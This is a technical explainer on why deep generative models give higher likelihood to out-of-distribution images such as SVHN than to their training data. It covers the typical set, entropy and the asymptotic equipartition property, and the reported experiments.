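# Typical sets, likelihood and out-of-distribution inputs in generative models

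## Density, probability mass and the typical set

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer fits to examples, such as photographs, and then uses to generate new ones. Such a model sometimes assigns a higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to the training images, yet it never generates images of that unfamiliar kind.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that this happens because, in high dimensions, the points a distribution produces are not the points where it is densest. Other researchers blame errors in the models or the visual simplicity of the images, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes the conjecture as disputed. Judging between these explanations requires some conventions from machine learning and some information theory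 from 1948.

### How a model yields a likelihood

In the detection literature, likelihood means the density or probability that a model assigns to an input, though statisticians usually use the word for a function of the parameters. Training mostly consists of adjusting the model's parameters to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training examples. Some families of model then let one compute the likelihood of a new input more directly than others.

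An autoregressive model takes the coordinates of an input in a fixed order (for an image, the colour values of one pixel after another) and predicts each from those before it. The chain rule of probability turns the predictions into a likelihood for the whole input, in the form that *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) gives:

log p(x) = Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

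The sum runs over all d coordinates, and the result is exact. A normalizing flow also gives an exact result. It passes the input x through an invertible function f to get a vector z = f(x) of the same size, and it assigns z a simple density, usually a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where the last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes volume around x. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, this formula handles the normalizing constant analytically. However, it requires every layer to be invertible and to have a Jacobian determinant that can be computed efficiently.

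Variational autoencoders give only an approximation of the likelihood. Such a model draws a hidden vector z from a simple prior distribution, and a decoder network turns z into a distribution over inputs. The likelihood of x is therefore an integral over all z, p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz, which cannot be computed exactly when the decoder is a neural network. Training instead maximises a lower bound on log p(x), called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) gets closer to the true value with annealed importance sampling, a Monte Carlo method, and checks the accuracy of the estimates with a second procedure.

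Diffusion models learn to undo noise that a fixed process adds to the data in many small steps. *Generative Models* (2026) treats their exact log-likelihood as intractable and derives an ELBO for them on the pattern of the variational autoencoder. There is also a way round. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) sets out a deterministic process, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), which carries data to noise through the same sequence of distributions as the random one. Following an input x₀ along this path to its endpoint x₁ gives

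log q₀(x₀) = log q₁(x₁) + ∫ ∇·u(x) dt

where u is the velocity along the path and its divergence ∇·u measures local stretching. This is the flow formula in continuous time. The identity is exact for the ODE, but a computer has to estimate the integral numerically. Generative adversarial networks, which yield no likelihood that anyone can compute or easily approximate, play no part in what follows.

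Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous model could reach unlimited density by concentrating it on exactly those numbers. The usual remedy is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every value. *Flow++* (2019) justifies this by defining the probability of the discrete image as the density integrated over the unit cube above it, P(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log p(x + u) over the noise is a lower bound on log P(x), which allows flows and autoregressive models to be compared on the same scale.

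That scale is bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of coordinates, or −log p(x) / (d log 2) if the logarithms are natural. Lower means more likely. Raw log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) recommends the division. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the result as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would use for each colour value, compared with 8 in an uncompressed file. Small differences on this scale correspond to large differences in likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, so a tenth of a bit per dimension comes to 307 bits over the whole image, a factor of about 10⁹² in likelihood.

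Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs from a distribution other than the one the model was trained on. The oldest method flags inputs of low likelihood. It relies on the premise that the model gives higher density to in-distribution data, which the puzzle calls into question. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a comparison of detectors for recordings of brain activity, includes this method and states its premise.

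Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) reports AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold, though anyone who deploys a detector must still pick one. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. For example, if every OOD image had a higher likelihood than every in-distribution image, a detector that flags low likelihood would score 0, even though the likelihoods separate the two groups completely.

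### A biased coin

Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. The probability mass of a region is the density integrated over its volume. For discrete data, the probability of a single outcome replaces density, and the number of outcomes replaces volume. People easily confuse density and mass because in one dimension most samples usually land near the point of highest density.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/4. In 16 tosses, the most likely single sequence is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. Its probability is (3/4)¹⁶, or 1.0%. Any particular sequence with 12 heads and 4 tails has probability (3/4)¹² × (1/4)⁴, or 0.012%, which is 81 times less. But 1,820 sequences have 12 heads and only one has 16, so 12 heads comes up 22.5% of the time. All heads is therefore the best guess for the exact sequence, but it is nearly always wrong, and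 the number of heads is much more likely to be close to 12.

More tosses widen the gap in both directions at once:

| Tosses | Probability of all heads | All heads against one sequence with exactly three-quarters heads | Chance that 70–80% of tosses are heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0% | 81 times likelier | 22.5% |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.5 × 10¹¹ times likelier | about 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹¹⁹ times likelier | over 99.9% |

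If a coin lands heads three-quarters of the time, replacing a head with a tail divides a sequence's probability by three. A sequence of n tosses with a quarter tails is therefore less probable than all heads by a factor of 3^(n/4), or about 2^(0.40n). But the number of such sequences grows roughly as 2^(0.81n), so together they are more probable than all heads, by a factor that increases with n, even though each one becomes less probable relative to all heads.

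The example also relies on a choice to group sequences by their number of heads. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes typicality as a matter of whether a point belongs to a region of high mass, whereas a density-based detector evaluates the point alone. But a point belongs to many regions. Any single sequence of a thousand tosses has almost no mass of its own, so whether it belongs to a high-mass region depends on which other sequences are counted with it.

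### Entropy and the asymptotic equipartition property

Information theory has a way of making that choice for any distribution at all: group outcomes by their likelihood. The reference point is the entropy, the average negative log-likelihood of samples. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. For the biased coin a head has a negative log-probability of 0.415 bits and a tail one of 2 bits, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. Continuous distributions have a differential entropy, −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx, built in the same way from the density f. Unlike the discrete kind it can be negative.

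Lecture notes by Weissman, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Equipartition Properties*, define the typical set for sequences of n independent draws from one distribution. A sequence is ε-typical if

| −(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

which amounts to requiring that its probability lie between 2^(−n(H+ε)) and 2^(−n(H−ε)). In the coin example, a sequence with a fraction f of heads has a negative log-likelihood of 0.415f + 2(1 − f) bits per toss. At f = 3/4 this equals the entropy exactly. All heads gives 0.415, which misses the entropy by 0.396 bits however long the sequence, and so all heads lies outside the typical set for every smaller ε. The band from 70% to 80% heads in the table is the typical set for ε ≈ 0.079.

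The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that the probability of the typical set tends to 1 as n grows, for any ε above zero. Claude Shannon proved the original version in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. For independent draws the proof takes three lines. Independence makes the probability of the sequence a product, p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that

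−(1/n) log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [−log p(xᵢ)]

The right-hand side is the average of n independent copies of −log p(x), whose mean is by definition the entropy H, so the average converges to H by the law of large numbers. If −log p(x) has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n, and by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that the average differs from H by more than ε is at most σ²/(nε²). For the coin, σ² is about 0.47, so after 1,000 tosses the chance of leaving the 70–80% band is below 8% by this bound, and the true chance is far smaller.

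The definition of the typical set bounds its size. Every member has probability at least 2^(−n(H+ε)) and the total cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members. Each member also has probability at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), so once n is large enough for the set to hold a share 1 − ε of the probability, it has at least (1 − ε) 2^(n(H−ε)) members. Shannon concluded that, in practice, one can treat the long sequences as though there were 2^(nH) of them, each with probability 2^(−nH). Compression relies on this, since nH bits are then enough to label nearly everything the source will produce.

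The typical set is a tiny fraction of all possible sequences unless the outcomes are equally probable. For 1,000 tosses of the biased coin, the 70–80% band contains more than 99.9% of the probability but fewer than one in 10³² of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. "Equipartition" means only that typical sequences have similar log-probabilities after dividing by n. Their probabilities can still differ by a large factor. Within that band, a sequence with 800 heads is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times likelier than one with 700.

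The typical set differs from the smallest set that holds most of the mass. The smallest set is built by adding sequences in order of decreasing probability, starting with all heads, until their total probability reaches a chosen level such as 99%. Shannon showed that for any fixed level strictly between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the number of sequences in this set, divided by n, also tends to H. *Asymptotic Equipartition Property* (Trîmbiţaş, 2012) concludes that the two sets have the same size to first order in the exponent. The smallest set includes the mode (the point of highest density, here all heads), while the typical set excludes it. This difference doesn't affect the theorem, because one sequence carries almost no mass, but it does affect a detector. A detector that accepts the smallest set will accept all heads and one that accepts the typical set will reject it, although both have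 equally good guarantees about the sequences the coin actually produces.

### The shell of a Gaussian

Continuous distributions show the same effect, with volume doing the work that counting did for the coin. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density at a point x is (2π)^(−d/2) e^(−|x|²/2), where |x| is the distance from the origin, and so

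−log p(x) = (d/2) log 2π + |x|²/2

The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is highest at the origin and depends only on distance from it. Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang (2015) compute the mean and variance of the squared distance in *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities*. The squared distance is a sum of d independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so its mean is d and its variance is 2d. Its standard deviation, √(2d), grows much more slowly than d, so samples lie close to the sphere of radius √d when d is large. The derivative of the squared distance at that radius is 2√d, so the standard deviation of the distance itself is about √(2d)/(2√d) ≈ 0.71 for any large d, and the shell of samples does not thicken as its radius grows.

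Few samples from a high-dimensional standard Gaussian fall near the centre, where the density is greatest, because that region has very little volume. A thin layer at radius r has volume proportional to r^(d−1) and density proportional to e^(−r²/2), so its mass is proportional to r^(d−1) e^(−r²/2). The first factor increases with r and the second decreases, and their product peaks at r = √(d − 1). Everyday intuition about bell curves comes from the one-dimensional case, where the first factor is constant and the peak is at the origin.

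With d = 3,072, the size of a 32 by 32 colour image, the radius of the shell is 55.4, and about 84% of samples lie between 54.4 and 56.4. The log-density at the mode, which is the origin, exceeds that of an average sample by half the mean squared distance, d/2 = 1,536 nats, so the density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that at a typical sample. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of √(d/2), about 39 nats, so the mode is some 39 standard deviations above the average. Fradelizi and colleagues also give a bound on the upper tail, P(|Z|²/d − 1 > t) ≤ exp(−(d/2)[t − log(1 + t)]). With t = 0.2, this means that fewer than 2 samples in 10¹² lie further out than 60.7. By the matching bound for the lower tail, the chance that a sample lies within half the shell's radius of the origin is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

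In bits per dimension, the Gaussian's mode is 0.72 below the average, and the standard deviation of samples is 0.018. *StAD* (2026), which trains a small network to speed up likelihood estimates for diffusion models, reports mean values that differ from those of the standard estimator by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and about 0.07 on ImageNet, both with 32 by 32 images. These differences are small for most purposes, but they are about one and four times the Gaussian's standard deviation, so a test that compares inputs with a narrow typical band needs to use the same estimator for all its likelihoods.

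Nalisnick and colleagues connect the shell to the typical set by substituting the Gaussian's entropy, (d/2)(1 + log 2π), into the set's definition. For a single point, the constants cancel and the condition becomes ½ | d − |x|² | ≤ ε, where ε is here in nats for the whole point. Points at radius √d meet this condition for every ε, while the origin meets it only if ε is at least d/2. They illustrate this with a Gaussian whose mean is a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density under that distribution, but samples don't look like it because each one adds noise with a norm close to the shell's radius.

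A point can have the right likelihood without looking like a sample. The vector with 55.4 in its first coordinate and zero in the other 3,071 sits exactly on the shell, but no one will ever draw it, because its first coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the mean. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models for robotics, therefore describes a typical sample as one for which several statistics, including the likelihood, are near their expected values. The definition in this section, which the OOD literature adopted, constrains only the likelihood, though information theory also has stricter definitions.

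### What the theorem assumes

The proof for the coin assumed independent draws from one distribution, and the Gaussian calculation assumed independent coordinates. Neither assumption holds for images, where neighbouring pixels have similar values. The theorem also holds for dependent sources if they are stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if its statistics do not change along the sequence. It is ergodic if every long sequence it produces, apart from a set with probability zero, shows the same frequencies of letters, pairs of letters and so on, which Shannon calls "statistical homogeneity". For these sources, the theorem uses the entropy per symbol, which accounts for dependence on earlier symbols, instead of the entropy of a single draw.

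Shannon contrasts ergodic sources with mixed ones, where one of several sources is picked at random at the start and then produces the entire sequence. The theorem can fail for a mixed source. Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or the biased one, with equal probability, and tosses it n times. As n grows, the negative log-likelihood under the mixture settles near 1 bit per toss if the coin is fair and near 0.811 if it is biased. The entropy is the average of the two, about 0.906 bits per toss, and long sequences almost never have a value near it. For any ε below 0.09, the probability of the typical set therefore tends to 0 instead of 1, so high dimension alone does not ensure that the typical set contains the samples.

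Bobkov and Madiman (2010), in *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions*, ask whether −log f(X) concentrates around the entropy when X has many dimensions. They write that in general "there is no reason for such a concentration property to hold", but prove that it does for log-concave densities, which have the form e^(−U(x)) with U convex. Examples include the Gaussian, the exponential distribution and the uniform distribution on a convex body. For every log-concave density in d dimensions, the probability that −log f(X) differs from the entropy by t√d or more is at most 2e^(−t/16), even if the coordinates are dependent. Bobkov and Madiman observe that such a distribution is effectively uniform over its typical set.

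The constant of 1/16 is loose, but the exact upper limit on the variance is known. Fradelizi and colleagues give a short proof, after two earlier independent ones, that the variance of the log-density is at most d for any log-concave density, and that independent exponential coordinates reach that limit. At d = 3,072, the standard deviation is therefore at most 55.4 nats, compared with 39.2 for the Gaussian. Every log-concave distribution thus has something like the Gaussian's thin shell.

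Log-concavity is a strong condition. It requires the density halfway between two points to be at least the geometric mean of their densities. The point halfway between a photograph of a frog and one of a ship is a double exposure. A distribution over photographs should make double exposures rare, so it is probably not log-concave. Log-concavity is sufficient for log-likelihoods to concentrate but not necessary, so those of images may still concentrate for some other reason, and whether they do has to be measured.

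### From long sequences to a single input

A detector commonly tests one image at a time, whereas the asymptotic equipartition property concerns long sequences. Nalisnick and colleagues define the typical set over sequences of N independent draws, each a complete image. A sequence is typical if its average negative log-likelihood lies within ε of the model's entropy. Under this definition, the property holds for any distribution of images, provided the draws are independent and the entropy is finite. It gives no information about a single image, because N is then 1 and there is nothing to average.

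The definition can apply to a single image if its coordinates are treated as the draws, as Nalisnick and colleagues do in a footnote. If the likelihood factorises over coordinates, so that log p(x) = Σⱼ log p(xⱼ), the definition can act "dimension-wise instead of across observations", with the image's 3,072 colour values serving as the long sequence. This is sound for the Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent. An image model factorises only by the chain rule, so each term depends on the coordinates before it. The log-likelihood is still a sum of 3,072 terms, but the terms are dependent, and the law of large numbers applies to such a sum only under a further condition that limits the dependence.

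Barkley and colleagues make the same step from sequences to single draws more quickly. They call it natural to speak of typicality for sequences of length one from a high-dimensional distribution, and give the Gaussian as the example. They then build their detector on the intuition that high-dimensional distributions place virtually all their mass where −log p(x) is close to the entropy. This is a reasonable working hypothesis for a detector, and experiments can test it, but it is false in general, as Bobkov and Madiman's argument and the two-coin example show.

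Suppose half of all images came from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and half from a Gaussian with 10% more contrast, meaning a standard deviation of 1.1 in each coordinate. The samples now occupy two shells, at radii of about 55.4 and 61.0. Their average negative log-likelihoods differ by 3,072 × log 1.1, or 293 nats, and the entropy of the mixture lies between them, roughly 146 nats from each. Within each shell, the negative log-likelihood still has a standard deviation of 39 nats. A band extending two of these standard deviations on either side of the entropy would hold about 95% of samples from a single Gaussian, but it holds only about 4% of samples from the mixture.

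*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* defines the typicality of an input as the absolute difference between its negative log-likelihood and an estimate of the entropy, which is the average negative log-likelihood of held-out in-distribution data. This score can be computed for any model with a usable likelihood. How much it can detect depends on how tightly the log-likelihoods of ordinary inputs cluster. When they cluster as tightly as the Gaussian's do, an input 0.1 bits per dimension from the average is more than five standard deviations away. When they spread widely, a threshold wide enough to accept ordinary inputs also accepts every OOD input with a log-likelihood in the same range. The score also depends on the coordinates in which the model measures density, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can change which points are dense.

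The average negative log-likelihood of M independent images has a standard deviation √M times smaller than that of one image, for any distribution with finite variance. In the example with two levels of contrast, the average over a batch of 100 ordinary images is close to the entropy, with a standard deviation of about 15 nats, although hardly any image in the batch has a negative log-likelihood near that value.

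## The likelihood anomaly and the typical-set explanation

A neural network can give confident but wrong outputs for inputs that differ greatly from its training data. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) described a way to catch such inputs and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The method flags inputs of low likelihood, because the network had few examples to learn from where the density of the training data is low. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives the resulting novelty score as S(x) = −log p(x).

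The rule is one-sided and never rejects an input for being too likely. Nalisnick and colleagues reviewed methods of this kind in 2019 and found none that treated abnormally high density as a sign of novelty. By then, three groups had shown that this was a serious gap.

### The discovery of 2018

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the rule on Glow, a normalizing flow for images. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed its likelihoods for SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. They trained another on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale thumbnails of clothing, and computed its likelihoods for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their own training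 images, by about one bit per dimension:

| Images evaluated | Bits per dimension, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension, Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Test images from the other dataset (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A constant image (grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

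Fewer bits per dimension mean higher likelihood. The gap between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in likelihood. Histograms of the log-likelihoods show the whole SVHN distribution shifted upwards, so the gap is not due to a few odd images. Random noise gets a far lower likelihood than photographs, as Bishop's rule predicts.

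The same thing happened with other training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN images than to the faces. Another, trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet images. It also assigned slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

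The effect disappears when the training and out-of-distribution datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. SVHN therefore gets a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two the model was trained on. A detector tested only on the reversed pairs would appear to perform very well.

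Two other groups found the anomaly at about the same time. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, also trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect SVHN. The AUROC was 0.075, so the likelihoods separated the datasets well but in the wrong order. They got 0.423, only slightly worse than guessing, with a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, got 0.158 with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

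The anomaly doesn't affect every kind of OOD input. The PixelCNN++ model of Hendrycks and colleagues reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Gaussian noise and about 0.75 on two datasets of scenes and places, compared with 0.52 on CIFAR-100. The Glow model of Choi and colleagues reached 0.756 on CelebA and 0.938 on a shrunken version of ImageNet. Any explanation therefore has to cover both the dataset pairs where low likelihood indicates novelty and those where it doesn't.

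### Attempts to make it go away

The 2018 experiments ruled out several simple causes. Nalisnick and colleagues found the anomaly in all three types of model they tried (a flow, the autoregressive PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder), so neither a single architecture nor the variational autoencoder's approximate likelihood explains it. The anomaly appeared throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

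They also examined the two terms in a flow's log-likelihood, log p(z) and the volume term log |det ∂f/∂x|. SVHN images were slightly less likely than CIFAR-10 images under the latent density p(z), but the volume term favoured SVHN by more than enough to reverse the order. This suggested that the volume term caused the anomaly, so they trained a version of Glow in which it is the same for every input. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. In this constant-volume model, the difference can come only from p(z), which for a standard Gaussian means that the model maps SVHN images closer to the origin than CIFAR-10 images.

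Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a remedy called Outlier Exposure, which trains the model on examples of what it should reject. They fine-tuned PixelCNN++ for two epochs with a penalty whenever images from a large auxiliary collection were not sufficiently less likely than CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758, even though the auxiliary collection was not SVHN. The network can therefore represent a density that ranks most SVHN house numbers below CIFAR-10 photographs, but ordinary likelihood training does not produce one.

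Diffusion models, which have replaced flows for most image generation, show the anomaly too. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found it in both flows and diffusion models, on greyscale and colour datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports the same ordering of SVHN and CIFAR-10 using the evidence lower bound instead of the exact likelihood, and *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* reports it using the likelihood from a single denoising step. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also finds that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN the higher likelihood, but gets much better detection by measuring likelihood on the internal features of an image classifier.

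### High likelihood without samples

Yet the models do not generate the images to which they assign such high likelihood. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues pointed out that samples from the model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like SVHN images. The all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tested on the FashionMNIST model, but they never saw the model generate one.

Inspecting samples can only put an upper limit on a region's probability mass. If none of 10,000 samples shows a house number, the mass of house numbers could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The published likelihoods are compatible with far smaller values. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension, which is 0.332 fewer than the model trained on CIFAR-10, or 1,020 bits fewer over all 3,072 coordinates. Suppose a generator draws from the SVHN model with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁰,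 or about 10⁻³⁰⁷, and otherwise draws from a model of CIFAR-10 that gives house numbers no density. It would give SVHN test images an average of 2.389 bits per dimension, the anomalous value in the table, but in practice its samples would never include a house number.

The two halves of the puzzle are consistent because, as Kamkari and colleagues point out, OOD inputs can have high likelihood and still never appear in samples if they belong to a region of low probability mass. This holds under every explanation of the anomaly. The explanations differ on why the density in that region is high. In the imaginary generator, a tiny error makes it high, since the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs presumably contains no house numbers. But density can also be high in a region of low probability mass when the model matches the true distribution exactly.

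### Why lower variance raises likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation in 2018, based on how widely the pixel values of each dataset vary. Let p be the model's density, p* the distribution of the training data and q some other distribution. The anomaly occurs when the average of log p(x) over q exceeds its average over p*. They approximate log p by its second-order Taylor expansion around a point x₀, and suppose that both datasets have x₀ as their mean. The constant terms then cancel, the first-order terms average to zero, and the difference between the two averages is approximately

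½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*) }

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, ∇² log p is the matrix of second derivatives and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the log-density curves downwards in every direction from x₀, its second derivatives are negative. A dataset that varies less than the training data in every direction then makes the whole expression positive, and so gets the higher likelihood.

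For the constant-volume Glow, with SVHN as q and CIFAR-10 as p*, the expression becomes

(1/2σ²) (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and each α depends on the model's weights for one colour channel. The numbers are the amounts by which the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each channel, summed over all pixels. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. This would explain why neither longer training nor an ensemble removed the anomaly. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

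Two further predictions of the argument agree with the experiments. First, datasets with smaller variance should have higher likelihoods. This matches the order of the colour datasets' likelihoods under the model trained on ImageNet, since ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest. Second, reducing an image's contrast should make it more likely. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved all pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose, even though the images still showed the same things.

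A pair of concentric Gaussians shows the same effect without any approximation. Let the model be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and let the OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance s² in every coordinate. The model's log-density at x is a constant minus |x|²/2. The average of |x|² is d for the model's own samples and ds² for the OOD inputs, so the OOD inputs score higher by an average of

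d(1 − s²)/2 nats

With d = 3,072 and s² = 0.5, this is 768 nats, or 0.36 bits per dimension. The log-likelihoods of the model's own samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so almost every OOD input has a higher likelihood than almost every sample. A detector that flags low likelihood would have an AUROC of 0. Yet the OOD inputs lie near a sphere of radius 39.2, well inside the shell of radius 55.4 where the model's samples concentrate, and the chance that the model generates a point within the smaller radius is below 10⁻¹²⁸.

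Swapping the Gaussians removes the anomaly. If the model is the narrower one, samples from the wider one score lower by an average of d(1/s² − 1)/2 nats, or 1,536 nats in this example. With the original, wider model, the anomaly can occur even if the means differ. If the centre of the OOD inputs is a distance m from the model's, their average |x|² rises to m² + ds², and they still score higher on average as long as m² is less than d(1 − s²). A small dataset of low-contrast images could therefore be somewhat off-centre and still score higher on average than the training data.

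The model in this example is perfect because it is the distribution that generates the in-distribution data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, observe that the second-order argument likewise implies that another dataset can score higher even when the model matches the training distribution exactly. They add that the quadratic expansion amounts to treating the model as a Gaussian.

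### How much of the gap variance explains

Nalisnick and colleagues describe their approximation as crude. It treats pixels as uncorrelated and applies the expansion far from x₀, as the means of CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by up to 38 of the 256 levels in some coordinates. The derivation for arbitrary weights covers only the constant-volume model. The approximation correctly predicts the sign of the gap, but not necessarily its size.

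In their figures, the total variance of SVHN over pixels and channels is about 18% lower than that of CIFAR-10. With s² = 0.82, the formula for concentric Gaussians gives SVHN an advantage of about 270 nats, or 0.13 bits per dimension. The observed gap in the ordinary Glow model is 1.075 bits per dimension. If the model behaves like a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the overall spread of pixel values therefore accounts for roughly an eighth of the gap.

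Correlations between pixels allow a larger effect. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix measures variation in each direction relative to the training data's variation in that direction. Photographs vary less in fine detail than in overall brightness, so a dataset with even less fine detail gains likelihood in many directions at once. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) fitted such a Gaussian directly to the pixels of three datasets and flagged images with low likelihood. The AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.02 when the Gaussian was fitted to CIFAR-10, 0.03 for CelebA and 0.00 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The corresponding autoregressive networks scored 0.16, 0.15 and 0.05. The anomaly is thus even stronger in a model with no deep network, which counts against attributing it to something peculiar to deep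 learning.

But a Gaussian cannot produce all of Glow's gap. A Gaussian's log-density at its mode exceeds that of an average sample by d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, whatever its covariance, so no dataset can have a larger advantage than this. SVHN's advantage is 1.075 bits per dimension, and the constant grey image's is 2.875. Glow's learned density must therefore have much higher peaks, relative to an average sample, than any Gaussian.

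### The typical-set explanation

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typicality as the general explanation. They reasoned that an image with 3,072 coordinates has enough dimensions to suspect something like the Gaussian shell, and they saw a close parallel between the Gaussian's mode and the all-black image. Wang and colleagues presented a similar argument in 2020 as a possible explanation, and Barkley and colleagues still relied on it in 2025 for their diffusion-based detector. It has four premises:

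1. Samples from a high-dimensional distribution almost always fall in its typical set.
2. The regions of highest density can lie outside the typical set.
3. The OOD inputs with anomalously high likelihood lie in such regions of the model's distribution.
4. A detector should therefore test whether an input is in the typical set, and so flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low.

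If this is right, the error lies in Bishop's one-sided threshold, not in the models. Images of house numbers have a high likelihood under the model for the same reason that all heads is the most likely sequence from a coin biased towards heads. Wang and colleagues explicitly conclude that the failure of likelihood tests does not by itself show that a model is badly calibrated.

Dense regions can certainly lie outside the typical set, as they do for a Gaussian. The claim that samples almost always fall in the typical set is a theorem only under conditions such as ergodicity or log-concavity. Wang and colleagues note that many distributions that arise in practice do not meet these conditions, so for photographs the claim is an empirical hypothesis.

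The figures for constant images suggest that Glow's density is not log-concave either. If p = e^(−U) is log-concave with its mode at the origin, convexity implies that U(x) − U(0) is at most x·∇U(x), and integration by parts shows that the average of x·∇U(x) over samples is d. The log-density at the mode can therefore exceed the samples' average log-density by at most d nats, or 1.44 bits per dimension. The grey image scores 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, so the model's samples would have to average 2.03 or less for its density to be log-concave. The CIFAR-10 test images average 3.464. Unless the model's samples are far more likely than CIFAR-10 images, the concentration theorem for log-concave densities does not apply to the model.

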